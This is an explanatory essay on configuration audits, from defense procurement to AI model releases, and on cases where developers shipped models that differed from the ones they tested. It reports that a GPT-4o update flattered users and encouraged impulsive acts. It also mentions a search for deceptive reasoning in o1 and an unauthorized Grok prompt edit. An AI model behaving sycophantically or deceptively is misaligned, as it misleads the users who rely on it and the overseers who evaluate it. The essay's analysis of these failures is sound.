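# Configuration audits for AI model releases: checking that the model tested is the model deployed

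## What is a configuration audit?

A configuration audit is a formal check that the product received is the one that was tested, and that the evidence covers it. Engineers who buy complicated equipment, especially for armed forces, do these audits before accepting an item. Defense engineering splits the audit into a functional configuration audit (FCA), which examines the evidence, and a physical configuration audit (PCA), which examines the item itself.

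Companies that build large AI models face the same question. They test a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, publish the results, and then offer the public a model under the same name, but the shared name doesn't prove that the two are identical. Both audits belong to configuration management, a discipline with a settled vocabulary for this sort of problem. A much simpler machine than an AI model is enough to explain these terms.

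### The vocabulary, applied to a pump

Suppose a refinery orders fifty pumps that must each move 300 litres of oil a minute at 150°C and run for 500 hours without leaking. The supplier builds a prototype with a shaft seal of fluorocarbon rubber, which tolerates that heat, and the prototype passes. Then fluorocarbon seals run short, so the supplier fits nitrile rubber seals of the same size, which harden and crack in oil that hot. The pumps with nitrile seals look identical to the prototype from the outside.

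The US Department of Defense's military standard *Configuration Management* (1992), better known as MIL-STD-973, defines a configuration as the functional and physical characteristics of a product "as set forth in technical documentation and ultimately achieved in a product". An audit is possible because auditors can compare the documentation with the product itself. Under the standard, functional characteristics include speed, reliability and safety. The pump's functional characteristics are its flow, its tolerance of heat and its freedom from leaks. Its physical characteristics are its dimensions and materials, including the rubber in the seal.

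A configuration item is a piece of hardware or software that someone has chosen to control separately. Under the 1992 standard, the government made that choice. The refinery might treat the whole pump as one item, so that a new seal counts as a change to the pump. Or it might give the seal assembly its own identity and records. The choice matters because people tend to lose track of changes to parts that nobody has listed.

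A baseline is an approved description of the product at a point in time, against which people define changes. Defense practice uses three baselines. The functional baseline describes what the system must do, the allocated baseline assigns a share of those requirements to each item, and the product baseline describes the detailed design. For the pump, "300 litres a minute at 150°C" belongs to the functional baseline, and the fluorocarbon seal and its part number belong to the product baseline. A pump with the nitrile seal immediately departs from the product baseline, but only evidence can show whether it still meets the functional baseline.

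Change control is the procedure for moving from one approved description to the next. Somebody proposes and justifies a change, others evaluate it, and a person with authority approves or rejects it before anyone builds it in. In a well-run programme, the record of the new seal would show what changed, why (the shortage), who approved it, and what evidence they required, presumably another 500 hours in hot oil. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the Pentagon's 2001 guidance handbook, distinguishes interchangeable items, which can replace another item without special selection for fit or performance, from substitutes, which can do so only under specified conditions or in particular applications. The nitrile seal fits the groove but is a substitute, because it works only in cooler oil.

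A buyer can knowingly accept a departure from the approved documentation by granting a deviation, which is a written, limited permission. For example, the refinery might accept ten nitrile pumps for a line that carries cool oil and leave the drawing unchanged. An engineering change, by contrast, permanently revises the documentation. The 1992 standard used "deviation" only for permission granted before manufacture, and "waiver" for accepting an item found during or after manufacture to depart from requirements. The later handbook uses "deviation" for both.

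Status accounting is the record-keeping that makes all of this traceable. The 1992 standard requires the records to include the approved documentation, the status of every proposed change, deviation and waiver, the progress of approved changes, and the configuration of every unit in service. If the records are good, the refinery can find out in minutes, without opening the pumps, that pumps 1 to 20 have fluorocarbon seals and pumps 21 to 50 have nitrile ones.

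### Why passing one audit does not mean passing the other

In a functional configuration audit (FCA), the auditors compare the requirements with the results of tests and analyses to establish that the design does what it should. In a physical configuration audit (PCA), they compare the item as built with its design documentation to establish that the supplier built that design. *Configuration Management Best Practices* (Duncan and Lager, 2014) makes much the same distinction, and Lager also wrote the Pentagon's handbook.

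If the pump's drawing is unchanged, the design passes its FCA, because the approved drawing shows a fluorocarbon seal, the prototype had one, and the test records are in order. The delivered pump has a nitrile seal, so it fails its PCA. The FCA could not have caught the swap, because the auditors were reading records from a different pump. Conducting the FCA on a different pump is normal practice. Under the US Air Force Electronic Systems Division's *Guide for Technical Reviews and Audits* (1971), an early statement of both procedures, auditors could conduct the FCA on a prototype or preproduction article, provided it was representative of what would go into production.

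A pump can also pass its PCA and fail its FCA. Suppose the supplier uses the fluorocarbon seal throughout and every delivered pump matches its drawing, but the test engineers only ran the prototype at 90°C, so nobody has shown that the pump holds at 150°C. *MIL-HDBK-61A* includes both kinds of problem in its definition of a deficiency, which is either a departure from the item's approved documentation or inadequate documentation that leads to units that do not meet the requirements.

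In a worse case, the pump passes both audits and still leaks. In March the auditors carry out the FCA on the records of the fluorocarbon prototype. In April the supplier changes the drawing to show nitrile and gets it signed without a new test. In May the PCA team finds a nitrile seal in the pump, which matches the drawing. Each audit is sound on its own, but together they miss the fault because nobody checks that the documentation in May still describes the article whose records the auditors read in March.

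The 1971 guide had provisions that close this gap, if people follow them. The FCA team had to review the contractor's list of drawings to make sure the contractor had documented the physical configuration of the item that produced the test data. For the PCA, the contractor had to identify all changes made during testing. With both records, an auditor can compare the tested pump with the delivered pump and ask about every difference. For AI models, this comparison seems to be the most useful part of the audit process.

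Another difficulty is that the PCA under the 1971 guide took place on the first article, and every later change had to go through a formal change proposal. If the seals run short at pump 21, the PCA is already over, and the refinery depends on change control. Duncan and Lager add that operators must periodically check products already in use against the current baseline documentation and, in particular, confirm that approved modifications have been made.

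### From military requirement to industry standard

Configuration management came out of American weapons procurement. *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* traces it to the 1950s, when people on the missile programmes found that prototypes were already in orbit and that the records of changes to them were poor, especially for part numbers. An Air Force manual on the subject followed in 1962. By about 1970 the two audits had their present names and their place in a sequence. The Electronic Systems Division's guide, which cites a Pentagon policy memorandum of May 1970, lists a review of system requirements, several design reviews, the FCA, the PCA and a formal qualification review, in that order.

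For some years, the audit requirements were part of MIL-STD-1521B, an Air Force standard on technical reviews. MIL-STD-973, issued in April 1992 to consolidate rules from several documents, took over these requirements. The cancellation notice for MIL-STD-1521B, the U.S. Air Force's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipments, and Computer Software* (1996), records the transfer.

MIL-STD-973 lasted eight years. Gurule and Christensen (2015), in *EIA-649-1 Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*, attribute its cancellation to the acquisition reforms of the period. A 1996 law directed federal agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies, and the Pentagon cancelled many of its own to save money. It adopted EIA-649, an industry standard for configuration management, and then cancelled MIL-STD-973 in 2000. The rule that removed the old standard from procurement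 regulations, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Cancellation of MIL-STD-973, Configuration Management* (2001), dates the cancellation to 20 September 2000 and lists no replacement. A later notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-973 (Notice 5)* (2009), instead gives 30 September and offers EIA-649 as a replacement, on the grounds that it nearly duplicates the older text.

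That last judgement looks generous. EIA-649 sets out principles, and the foreword to its 2011 edition explained that it was not written as a requirements document. Gurule and Christensen report that defense contracts applied it inconsistently as a result. In 2010 the Air Force asked for several of the old military standards back, including MIL-STD-973, and a year later a working group found that no existing standard met the Pentagon's needs. This led to a supplement, EIA-649-1, issued in November 2014 after more than 3,750 comments. It turns the principles into "shall" statements that a buyer can put in a contract. The current version is SAE International's *EIA649_1A Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts* (2020).

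The main standard now in force is SAE International's *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019), which is revision C of a text first issued in May 1998. SAE International, an American engineering association, later took over the text. DIN Media, a German seller of standards, lists the 2019 edition as current and the 2011 edition as withdrawn. The standard has five functions: planning, identification, change management, status accounting, and verification and audit. Its scope is deliberately wide, and its examples of a product include an airplane, software and a machine screw.

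In all these editions, audits depended on the contract. Under the 1971 guide, the buying agency decided which audits it wanted and wrote them into the statement of work, and MIL-STD-973 applied only as far as a contract invoked it. A supplier submits to a configuration audit because a customer with bargaining power has asked for one.

### The terms of an AI release

A modern AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. A comparatively short program uses the weights to turn an input into an output. The developer sets the weights in a training run, in which a large cluster of computers adjusts them in small steps using enormous quantities of text and other data, sometimes for months. The developer saves the weights at intervals, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Two checkpoints from the same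 run are different files and may behave differently.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing checkpoint, usually much shorter than the original training, using chosen examples or feedback on the model's answers. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, write better code or refuse certain requests. Each round of fine-tuning produces new weights, even if the product's name stays the same.

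An evaluation is a test of a model, such as a set of exam questions, a simulated task like breaking into a computer network, or a week in which specialists try to get dangerous advice from the model. Developers commonly report the results in a system card, a document they publish around the time of release. The card also describes the model's intended uses and its safeguards against harmful use.

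Several of those measures lie outside the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions about the model's role and limits, which the model receives before the user's messages. An employee can rewrite it in an afternoon. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text into categories. Developers use classifiers to screen requests and answers and to block the ones they judge harmful. Many customers reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. These customers see a model identifier and the returned text, but not the weights or classifiers, which stay on the developer's machines.

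A developer's safety claim applies to a particular configuration because the evidence for it comes from testing that configuration. For example, a company might state that its model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a pathogen, based on evaluations of a certain checkpoint with a certain system prompt, with certain classifiers on or off, and with or without tools such as web search. If any of these differs in the released product, the company needs a further argument that the claim still holds. For the pump, that argument can be short, because an engineer can look up nitrile in a table of materials and reject it without running a test. Nobody has a comparable table for model weights. A developer that fine-tunes a model to be more helpful with chemistry homework cannot at present tell from the new weights alone whether the model will still refuse the questions it refused before.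 The developer has to run the evaluation again or argue that the change is too slight to matter. That argument is sometimes good, for instance when the only change is a corrected spelling mistake in the system prompt, but someone must still know exactly what the evaluators tested and what changed afterwards.

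## How are functional and physical configuration audits carried out in defense programs?

The Department of Defense's *Configuration Management Guidance* (2001), better known as *MIL-HDBK-61A*, describes both audits in detail. The handbook is only guidance, and according to its foreword, contractors need not comply even if someone cites it as a requirement. The Department of Defense (2020) replaced it in April 2020 with MIL-HDBK-61B, which is also only guidance. The steps below come from the 2001 edition.

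As with the older standards, the contract sets the obligations, and a buyer can take their wording from EIA-649-1, SAE International's *Configuration Management Requirements for Defense Contracts*. SAE advises against putting the whole document on contract, since needless requirements cost money and time. Gurule and Christensen describe a worksheet in EIA-649-1 that lists every "shall" statement by paragraph number, from which the buyer picks what the programme needs. The working group that drafted EIA-649-1 also revised 19 data item descriptions, which specify the documents a supplier must deliver. Two contracts that cite EIA-649-1 can therefore require quite different audits, and only a supplier's own contract shows what it had to prove.

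### Before the audit

The buyer first decides how much of the design to control. A performance specification for a pump fixes the flow and temperature but leaves the choice of seal to the supplier, while a detail specification fixes the seal too. The acquisition policy in force in 2001 called for performance specifications unless the government needed an identical item. As a result, the government normally conducted the FCA, and the contractor normally conducted the PCA without government involvement.

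The Department of Defense expects the request for proposals to state the audit requirements, and the contractor to respond with a configuration management plan that includes an audit schedule. An overall audit plan then lists the items and specific units to be audited, the place and dates, the team's make-up and the documents it will examine. PPI's *Configuration Audit Plan*, part of a library of systems engineering documents, makes such a plan a contract deliverable and requires the contractor to tie each audit's purpose to a contract requirement. Reviewers outside the programme may also check these arrangements. One task in the Aerospace Corporation's *Program Configuration Management/Data Management* is to check a prime contractor's plan for who will conduct the audits and how.

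The FCA normally follows the item's verification testing. The PCA needs an article in production configuration, so it comes at the same time or later, and auditors may do it in stages that follow the assembly line if the hardware is complicated. The agenda should be ready about 60 days before the audit. Unless the contract specifies otherwise, the audit takes place at the contractor's or a subcontractor's plant.

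The government and the contractor each supply a co-chair. Below them, sub-teams work in parallel on their own specialities. An FCA team might need people who know logistics, safety or human factors, depending on the item. A PCA team needs people who understand engineering design, drawing release, manufacturing and acceptance testing. The contractor provides the rooms, the documents, the minutes of earlier audits, and a list of all deviation requests and their status. It also provides staff from engineering, manufacturing and quality assurance.

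### The functional audit, requirement by requirement

The central document in an FCA is a matrix that the contractor prepares for each configuration item. It cross-references each requirement in section 3 of the specification, and each verification method in section 4, to a test plan, procedure and result, or to the documented result of a demonstration, inspection or analysis. A test takes measurements under controlled conditions, while a demonstration only shows that the item does what it should. An inspection examines the item, and an analysis relies on calculation or known data. With a few requirements added, the matrix for the refinery's pump might look like this.

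| Requirement | Method | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 300 litres a minute at 150°C | Test | Flow test procedure and report | Met |
| Runs for 500 hours without leaking | Test | Endurance test log | Met |
| Casing withstands twice the working pressure | Analysis | Stress calculation | Met |
| Fits the refinery's existing pipework | Inspection | Record of measurements | Met |
| One mechanic can change the seal in an hour | Demonstration | None on file | Open |

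For each row of the table, the auditors check that the test procedures comply with the specification, that the contractor followed the approved procedures, and that the results verify the requirement by the method the specification prescribes. The last row would become a finding. The fourth might too, if its measurements came from a drawing rather than from an actual pump.

A functional configuration audit (FCA) checks an item against its specification, not against what its users need. If a pump falls short of the specified flow, the contractor has to correct it without a change to the contract. If the pump meets the specification but the refinery finds that it actually needed 400 litres a minute, the remedy is usually a design change or a new contract term. Operational testing by the armed services may reveal a missed requirement, but the FCA does not focus on those results. For very large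 systems, auditors can check one functional area at a time, then hold a final summary audit to settle what remains open.

As under the 1971 guide, the documentation must reflect the item that produced the test data. For software, the Department of Defense also asks auditors to check that the test results reflect the correct version. If auditors find that the prototype had a different bearing from the one on the current drawing, every row that depends on the bearing lacks support until someone shows that the difference is harmless. The department states that an approved design change requires only the verification specified in the change proposal, not a complete retest and a new FCA each time. That verification can range from a simple analysis of similarity to the old design to a test programme about as long as the original.

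### The physical audit, from drawing to part

For a PCA, the contractor sets aside particular units by serial number and gives the auditors access to the places where it builds, inspects and tests them. The auditors also receive the engineering drawings, the final draft of the detail specification and the minutes of the FCA.

They do more than hold a part up against a drawing. Workers build from manufacturing instructions, so there are two places where an error can enter: between the drawing and the instructions, and between the instructions and the part. The auditors take a representative number of drawings, together with their instructions, and check that

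- the drawing number and revision on the instructions match the released drawing
- the list of materials in the instructions matches the parts list on the drawing
- the instructions include every approved change, and no drawing has more than five changes still waiting to be worked in
- the part and serial numbers on the item are correct
- part references run without a break from the top assembly drawing down to the single part.

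The checklist gives no sample size, so the team decides what counts as "representative." For the pump, they would find the seal's part number on the assembly drawing, trace it to the seal's drawing and to the instruction sheet at the assembly bench, and then open the pump. A nitrile seal could have entered at any of these points, and the remedy depends on which one.

The comparison is stricter for software. Each release comes with a version description document that lists what the supplier is delivering. Auditors compare the delivered software with that list and confirm that the software includes all required changes. They also ask to see that the program can be rebuilt from the source code held in the controlled library, using tools that the government owns or is due to receive. The rebuilt program must be identical to the one presented for audit. This guards against accepting a working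 program that nobody can trace to its source code. NASA's software engineering handbook similarly describes using configuration audits to check that a release contains every item it should, in the correct version.

Finally, the auditors examine the DD-250, the form the government uses to accept delivery. It must describe the delivered items accurately, list all shortages and all design changes not yet built in, and cite an approved deviation for every variance.

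According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the physical configuration audit (PCA) also verifies that any element redesigned after the functional configuration audit (FCA) still meets the performance specification. This matters because the PCA for hardware is commonly delayed until early production, which can leave months for the design to change. The gap is smaller for software, since the final version tested for the FCA normally becomes the production version, and the two audits can take place together.

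When the government buys to a performance specification, it conducts the FCA but leaves the PCA to the contractor. This weakens the check on late redesigns, because the company that made them also does the checking. Because some PCA concerns still apply in these purchases, the Department of Defense stopped assigning topics rigidly to one audit or the other. Under its table for performance-based purchases, the government's team covers the version description, software media, manuals and acceptance form at the FCA, while the comparison of drawings with equipment stays in the PCA.

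### A mismatch that three organisations missed

NASA's Apollo programme, though civilian, had a well-documented mismatch of the kind these audits look for. Beech Aircraft built the spacecraft's oxygen tanks, with heaters inside and thermostatic switches to cut the heaters off. The original specification called for a 28-volt supply. In 1965 the prime contractor, North American, revised it so that the heaters could run on the 65-volt supply at the launch site, but Beech did not change the switch specification.

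In March 1970, ground crews had trouble emptying one of these tanks and ran its heaters at 65 volts for about eight hours. The switches welded shut as they began to open, and the heat damaged wire insulation inside the tank. The tank then flew on Apollo 13 and failed on the way to the Moon. The board that investigated the accident found that NASA, North American and Beech had all missed the discrepancy when they reviewed the documentation. The qualification and acceptance tests also missed it because neither required the switches to open and close under load.

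A tank with the old switches could have matched its drawings. The fault arose because the design did not fully meet the revised requirement and there was no test to catch this. An FCA matrix with a row for operation at 65 volts would probably have exposed the fault, if someone had asked for evidence on the switches as well as the heaters.

### From finding to signature

Under Department of Defense procedure, an auditor who finds a problem writes down the contract or configuration document concerned, the item, the requirement, a description of the discrepancy and a recommendation. The sub-team leader approves the write-up, rejects it or returns it for more work. Approved write-ups go to an executive panel of the two chairs, key government and contractor staff, and selected government experts. The panel decides which problems to put to the contractor, numbers them and enters them in the official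 record.

The contractor typically has to respond to a finding within hours. It can agree and propose a remedy, supply information that resolves the finding, or dispute either the finding or its contractual obligation to fix it. The originator and team leader assess the reply, and the panel then closes the item or assigns further action with a due date. Both co-chairs sign every write-up.

After the audit visit, the contractor, or whoever else is assigned an action item, must report its completion with objective evidence. The chairs or their agents circulate periodic progress reports until every item is closed. Under *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the contractor has fulfilled the requirements only when the auditing side has seen every action item through to completion.

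The audit report includes certification sheets, for which the handbook has thirteen topics. Each sheet has a printed assertion followed by two boxes, one for acceptance and one that refers to attached discrepancies. The sub-team members and their chair sign below and attach a list of what they reviewed. On the sheet for test results, they assert that the contractor followed the approved procedures, that the reports are accurate and complete, and that the design meets its specification. On the drawing sheet, they assert that they compared the drawings with the equipment and found that the equipment included the latest changes. Another sheet covers the contractor's system for releasing and controlling engineering changes, which matters for every unit built after the audit.

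None of the thirteen assertions is that the tested article and the delivered article share a configuration, so nobody signs for that directly. The auditors' working list includes the check, and a reader can piece the answer together from several sheets and their attachments. The omission is understandable, given that the Pentagon grouped the sheets around the two audits, but it makes a complete set of signatures weaker evidence of a match than it appears to be.

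The sheets also have a legal use. According to a footnote in the handbook, courts deciding a contractor's liability consider whether the government exercised discretion over the design, and configuration audits help document that discretion.

### Deviations, waivers and variances

The buyer has already permitted some of the mismatches that an audit finds, by granting deviations for a stated number of units or a stated period. The Department of Defense merged waivers into deviations because the rules for the two were identical and people often confused them. The term has since changed to "variance". An Air Force process document, *Change Control*, attributes the change to the latest edition of EIA-649 in its revision history for November 2019, and the Pentagon's form was already called a "Request for Variance" when Gurule and Christensen wrote in 2015.

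The contractor classifies each deviation request, unless the contract gives that job to a government representative. A critical deviation involves safety or a requirement that the documentation classifies as critical. A major deviation affects attributes such as performance, reliability, durability or weight, and all others are minor. Using a nitrile seal in hot oil would be at least a major deviation, and a critical one if a leak could burn someone. The department authorises manufacture with a critical deviation only in the most extenuating circumstances and with a commanding officer's approval. A government control board decides on major requests, and minor ones normally go to a contract administration office or a material review board.

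A request for a departure must identify each affected unit by serial or lot number, explain why the contractor can't comply in time, and describe how it will prevent a recurrence. The item must still be suitable for use. Since the government is accepting less than it ordered, its contracting officer must negotiate something in return, such as a lower price. Repeated requests for the same departure are a sign that either the factory needs fixing or the requirement is too strict. If the requirement is too strict, the government should ask for a permanent change to the documentation.

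Document versions can need the same treatment as parts. Lockheed Martin's supplier rules require a seller that wants to work to a different version of a specified document to request a minor variance. One condition of the variance is that the new version is at least as good as the old one.

In a physical configuration audit, the auditors check that each temporary departure has an approved request. For example, if an approved deviation lists ten nitrile pumps by serial number and assigns them to the cool line, those ten are not a discrepancy, but an eleventh nitrile pump would be. Minor deviations are harder to track afterwards, because the department's list of status accounting tasks covers only critical and major requests.

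### Verification between audits, and when to audit again

An audit happens at a particular time, whereas configuration verification continues for as long as the contractor designs and builds the product. *MIL-HDBK-61A* divides verification into functional and physical parts, as it does the audits. For functional verification, the contractor runs qualification tests on one or more selected units, then a shorter acceptance test on every delivered unit or on a sample from each lot. For physical verification, the contractor confirms by inspection, process control or both that it has built what it designed. The auditors examine the product and the records of this work.

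Approved changes need verification too. When a change applies to every later unit on a production line, the contractor can normally verify it by confirming that the manufacturing instructions include it and then inspecting the first units made. Units already in service take longer to change, and some will have the change months before others, so the plan must specify how far to verify the change on each unit and what records to keep.

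According to *MIL-HDBK-61A*, the audit becomes easier as the government gains confidence in this routine. Where appropriate, the handbook even allows the government to validate the contractor's verification process instead of physically inspecting the product. This fits the wider reforms of the 1990s, which moved oversight from inspecting products to judging processes. A good argument for this approach is that a working process covers every unit, not just the few that an audit would inspect. But a sound process doesn't prove that a particular pump has the right seal, and the government's confidence rests largely on records that the contractor wrote. Occasional physical checks therefore seem worth keeping, if only to test whether that confidence is justified.

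One FCA per item or system is enough in principle. A PCA may need repeating during production, whether the government or the contractor controls the detailed design. The handbook's two examples are a production line restarting after several years of shutdown and a new contractor or vendor taking over a design that is complex or hard to manufacture. In both cases the drawings may be unchanged, but the people, tools and suppliers have probably changed, and each of them could introduce a difference that the drawings do not show.

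Units in service can also come to differ from their approved documentation. Mechanics take parts from one machine to repair another, make unauthorised changes, or skip the paperwork because they are overworked or in a hurry. Sometimes nobody can maintain or modify a unit until someone works out what it now contains. The handbook recommends inspecting the unit against its approved documentation, as in a PCA, and then either restoring the unit or correcting the record. Good status accounting makes such inspections rarer. The Department of Defense describes linked databases from which a manager could retrieve the as-built, as-delivered or as-modified configuration of any unit by serial number, and the as-tested configuration of software on any date.

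## Have AI developers released something other than what was tested?

Yes, developers have done this in several ways. The best-documented cases date from December 2024 to September 2025. In some, the developer had mentioned the difference, but only in a sentence or product label that few readers would notice. In others, nobody outside the company could have known. Users, journalists and outside testers reported most of the problems, after a model scored worse than expected or started to behave strangely.

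### An earlier checkpoint: o1

OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2024) reported tests under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for judging catastrophic risks. The policy allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with its safeguards in place. An internal advisory group rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

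The group based these ratings on what OpenAI called a "near-final" model. OpenAI mentioned this in one sentence of the card, after warning that figures for the production model might vary. Among the outside testers, METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, worked on an earlier checkpoint. The American and British AI safety institutes worked on "a version of the o1 model", but OpenAI did not say which version.

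Readers noticed because some of o1's scores were poor. Given 12 attempts at each hacking exercise, o1 solved 46% of the high-school problems and 13% of both the college and professional ones. Its predecessor, o1-preview, had solved 50%, 25% and 16%. When an analyst, Dylan Patel, asked publicly why the new model was worse, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, replied that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. The blogger thezvi collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, but had no substantive answer two days later.

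On 19 December, OpenAI added a section on the scope of testing (OpenAI, 2024). It had run the Preparedness tests and the external red teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour, on o1-near-final-checkpoint. It had tested refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and hallucinations on a newer checkpoint, o1-dec5-release. thezvi had concluded that the card was largely not about o1, and by this account he overstated the problem. But the tests on the older checkpoint determined whether OpenAI could release the model at all.

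OpenAI argued that the earlier results still applied because the later changes were small improvements in following formats and instructions, and the underlying base model was the same. The section offers no measurements to support this. The argument also fits the hacking exercises poorly, because the card attributes o1's weaker scores there largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. OpenAI later improved that skill in o1 but carried over the low scores. The final o1 might still have rated low for cybersecurity, but without a rerun, readers had to take that on trust.

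Testing a different configuration from the one released can be reasonable. OpenAI also tested "pre-mitigation" versions of o1, which lacked the final safety training, to estimate the worst the model could do if it did not refuse. Such tests give a more cautious estimate of risk. A developer can also test an early checkpoint and set its danger threshold low enough to allow for later gains in capability. OpenAI described no such margin for o1, and the released version was probably more capable than the earlier checkpoint it had tested.

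The revised card still has discrepancies an auditor would report. OpenAI wrote that it tested the safety of the model's written reasoning on the December release. But the main experiment in that part of the card, a search for deceptive reasoning in about 100,000 responses, used answers from o1-preview, and OpenAI reported the result as 0.17% of o1's responses. The new section also lists a single checkpoint for the red teaming, while the red-teaming section describes various snapshots between October and early December. These may be wording errors, but nobody can tell from the card alone. The card was also out of date by the time OpenAI clarified its scope. According to a footnote, OpenAI had launched an improved o1 two days earlier, on 17 December, which the card doesn't cover.

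### A larger computing budget: o3

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported o3's results on the semi-private test set of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and AI models had found hard. o3 scored 75.7% within the usual spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI also claimed that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems on which no other model had scored more than about 2%.

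The released model scored much lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, seven of the hundred tasks received no answer and were counted as wrong, so the true score could be up to seven points higher. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize warned against using the figure because answers to easier tasks tended to come back first.

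OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. The released model accepted images as well as text, while the December version handled only text, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but did not train the released model directly on it. OpenAI also said that the product did not offer the December level of test-time computing, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer.

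The FrontierMath gap is harder to interpret. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 and measured about 10%. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch said OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps), more computing, or different questions. OpenAI's result could have come from the 180 problems in the November 2024 edition, while Epoch used 290 problems from a February 2025 edition. The model had also changed, so nobody can divide the fifteen-point gap among these causes without running the December version on the February problems or the April version on the November ones.

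OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. After the release, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the production model was optimised for real-world use and speed, and might therefore score differently. TechRepublic concluded in *OpenAI’s o3* that readers should check version numbers before comparing scores. That seems fair, though a version number would not have been enough in this case, because the computing budget also affects the score.

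### A different fine-tune: Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. In its announcement, as Willison reproduced it on his blog, Meta cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena is a website that ranks models by votes from visitors, who put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

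The version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena was not the one that Meta had released. Meta's materials mentioned in fine print that the entry was optimised for conversation, which is an advantage when visitors vote on conversations. The news site TechCrunch first reported the difference. Two days after the release, LMArena stated that Meta should have made clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". In the statement, which Willison (2025) also quoted, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons for public review, promised to add the downloadable version and said it would tighten its rules. Once LMArena scored the unmodified version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

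A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Most developers do the same, but the complaint was that Meta had announced one variant with the rating of another. The announcement included the word "experimental", but readers had to know that this meant a separate set of weights.

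### Changes after release: GPT-4o, Grok and DeepSeek

An update after launch can make a model differ from the version that was tested. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive acts. The company said about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

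OpenAI had tested this update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Willison (2025), who quotes the company's account, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated results over those testers. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. Over four days, ChatGPT users could have used the old model, the new model, the new model with a modified prompt, and the old model again, all under the name GPT-4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised better training techniques, more evaluations and more opportunities for users to test models before release.

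In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone made an untested edit to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", as it had after a similar incident in February. The company said that the edit directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the review process for prompt changes. In its statement, which IT-Online reprinted, xAI promised extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders discuss them but can't prove that the servers load the published text.

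*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek offered a model under the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 and then replaced the model behind that name several times. DeepSeek recorded at least one of these replacements, the move to its V2.5 model, in its changelog. The paper reserves "silent update" for a change that materially affects behaviour without matching public disclosure, so a recorded replacement doesn't qualify, whereas Grok's new prompt does. But a customer who tested deepseek-chat in May 2024 and never read the changelog would later have been relying on results for a different model.

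### Faults in serving: Claude

A model's behavior can also change when nobody has deliberately changed the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure bugs had degraded the answers of its Claude models during August and early September. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second, a configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips, occasionally put stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones, into answers to English questions. The third, a fault in the compiler that translates code into instructions for those chips, could interfere with the selection of the next piece of text.

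Users complained before Anthropic understood the cause, which was hard to find partly because the bugs overlapped and affected different models on different hardware. The company said it never lowers quality to cope with demand, but admitted that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting. This case is more troubling for an auditor than o1 because Anthropic could have had the right weights on every machine and still given some customers a worse model than the one it evaluated.

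### What developers do now

Developers have become more precise about which version they tested. In January 2025, a few weeks after the o1 dispute, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* named both a near-final checkpoint and the launched one. OpenAI ran the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants on the near-final checkpoint, and judged that the resulting risk recommendations remained valid. It ran all other tests on the launched checkpoint. The card also compares o3-mini with the latest versions of live models such as GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o figures in two different cards may describe different versions of the model.

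Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the released snapshot, except for some capability figures, which are the highest results across several snapshots. Reporting the highest result is cautious for a safety case, because it is less likely to understate what the model can do. But a particular figure may come from a snapshot that no customer can use, so an auditor would want the score for each snapshot as well as the maximum.

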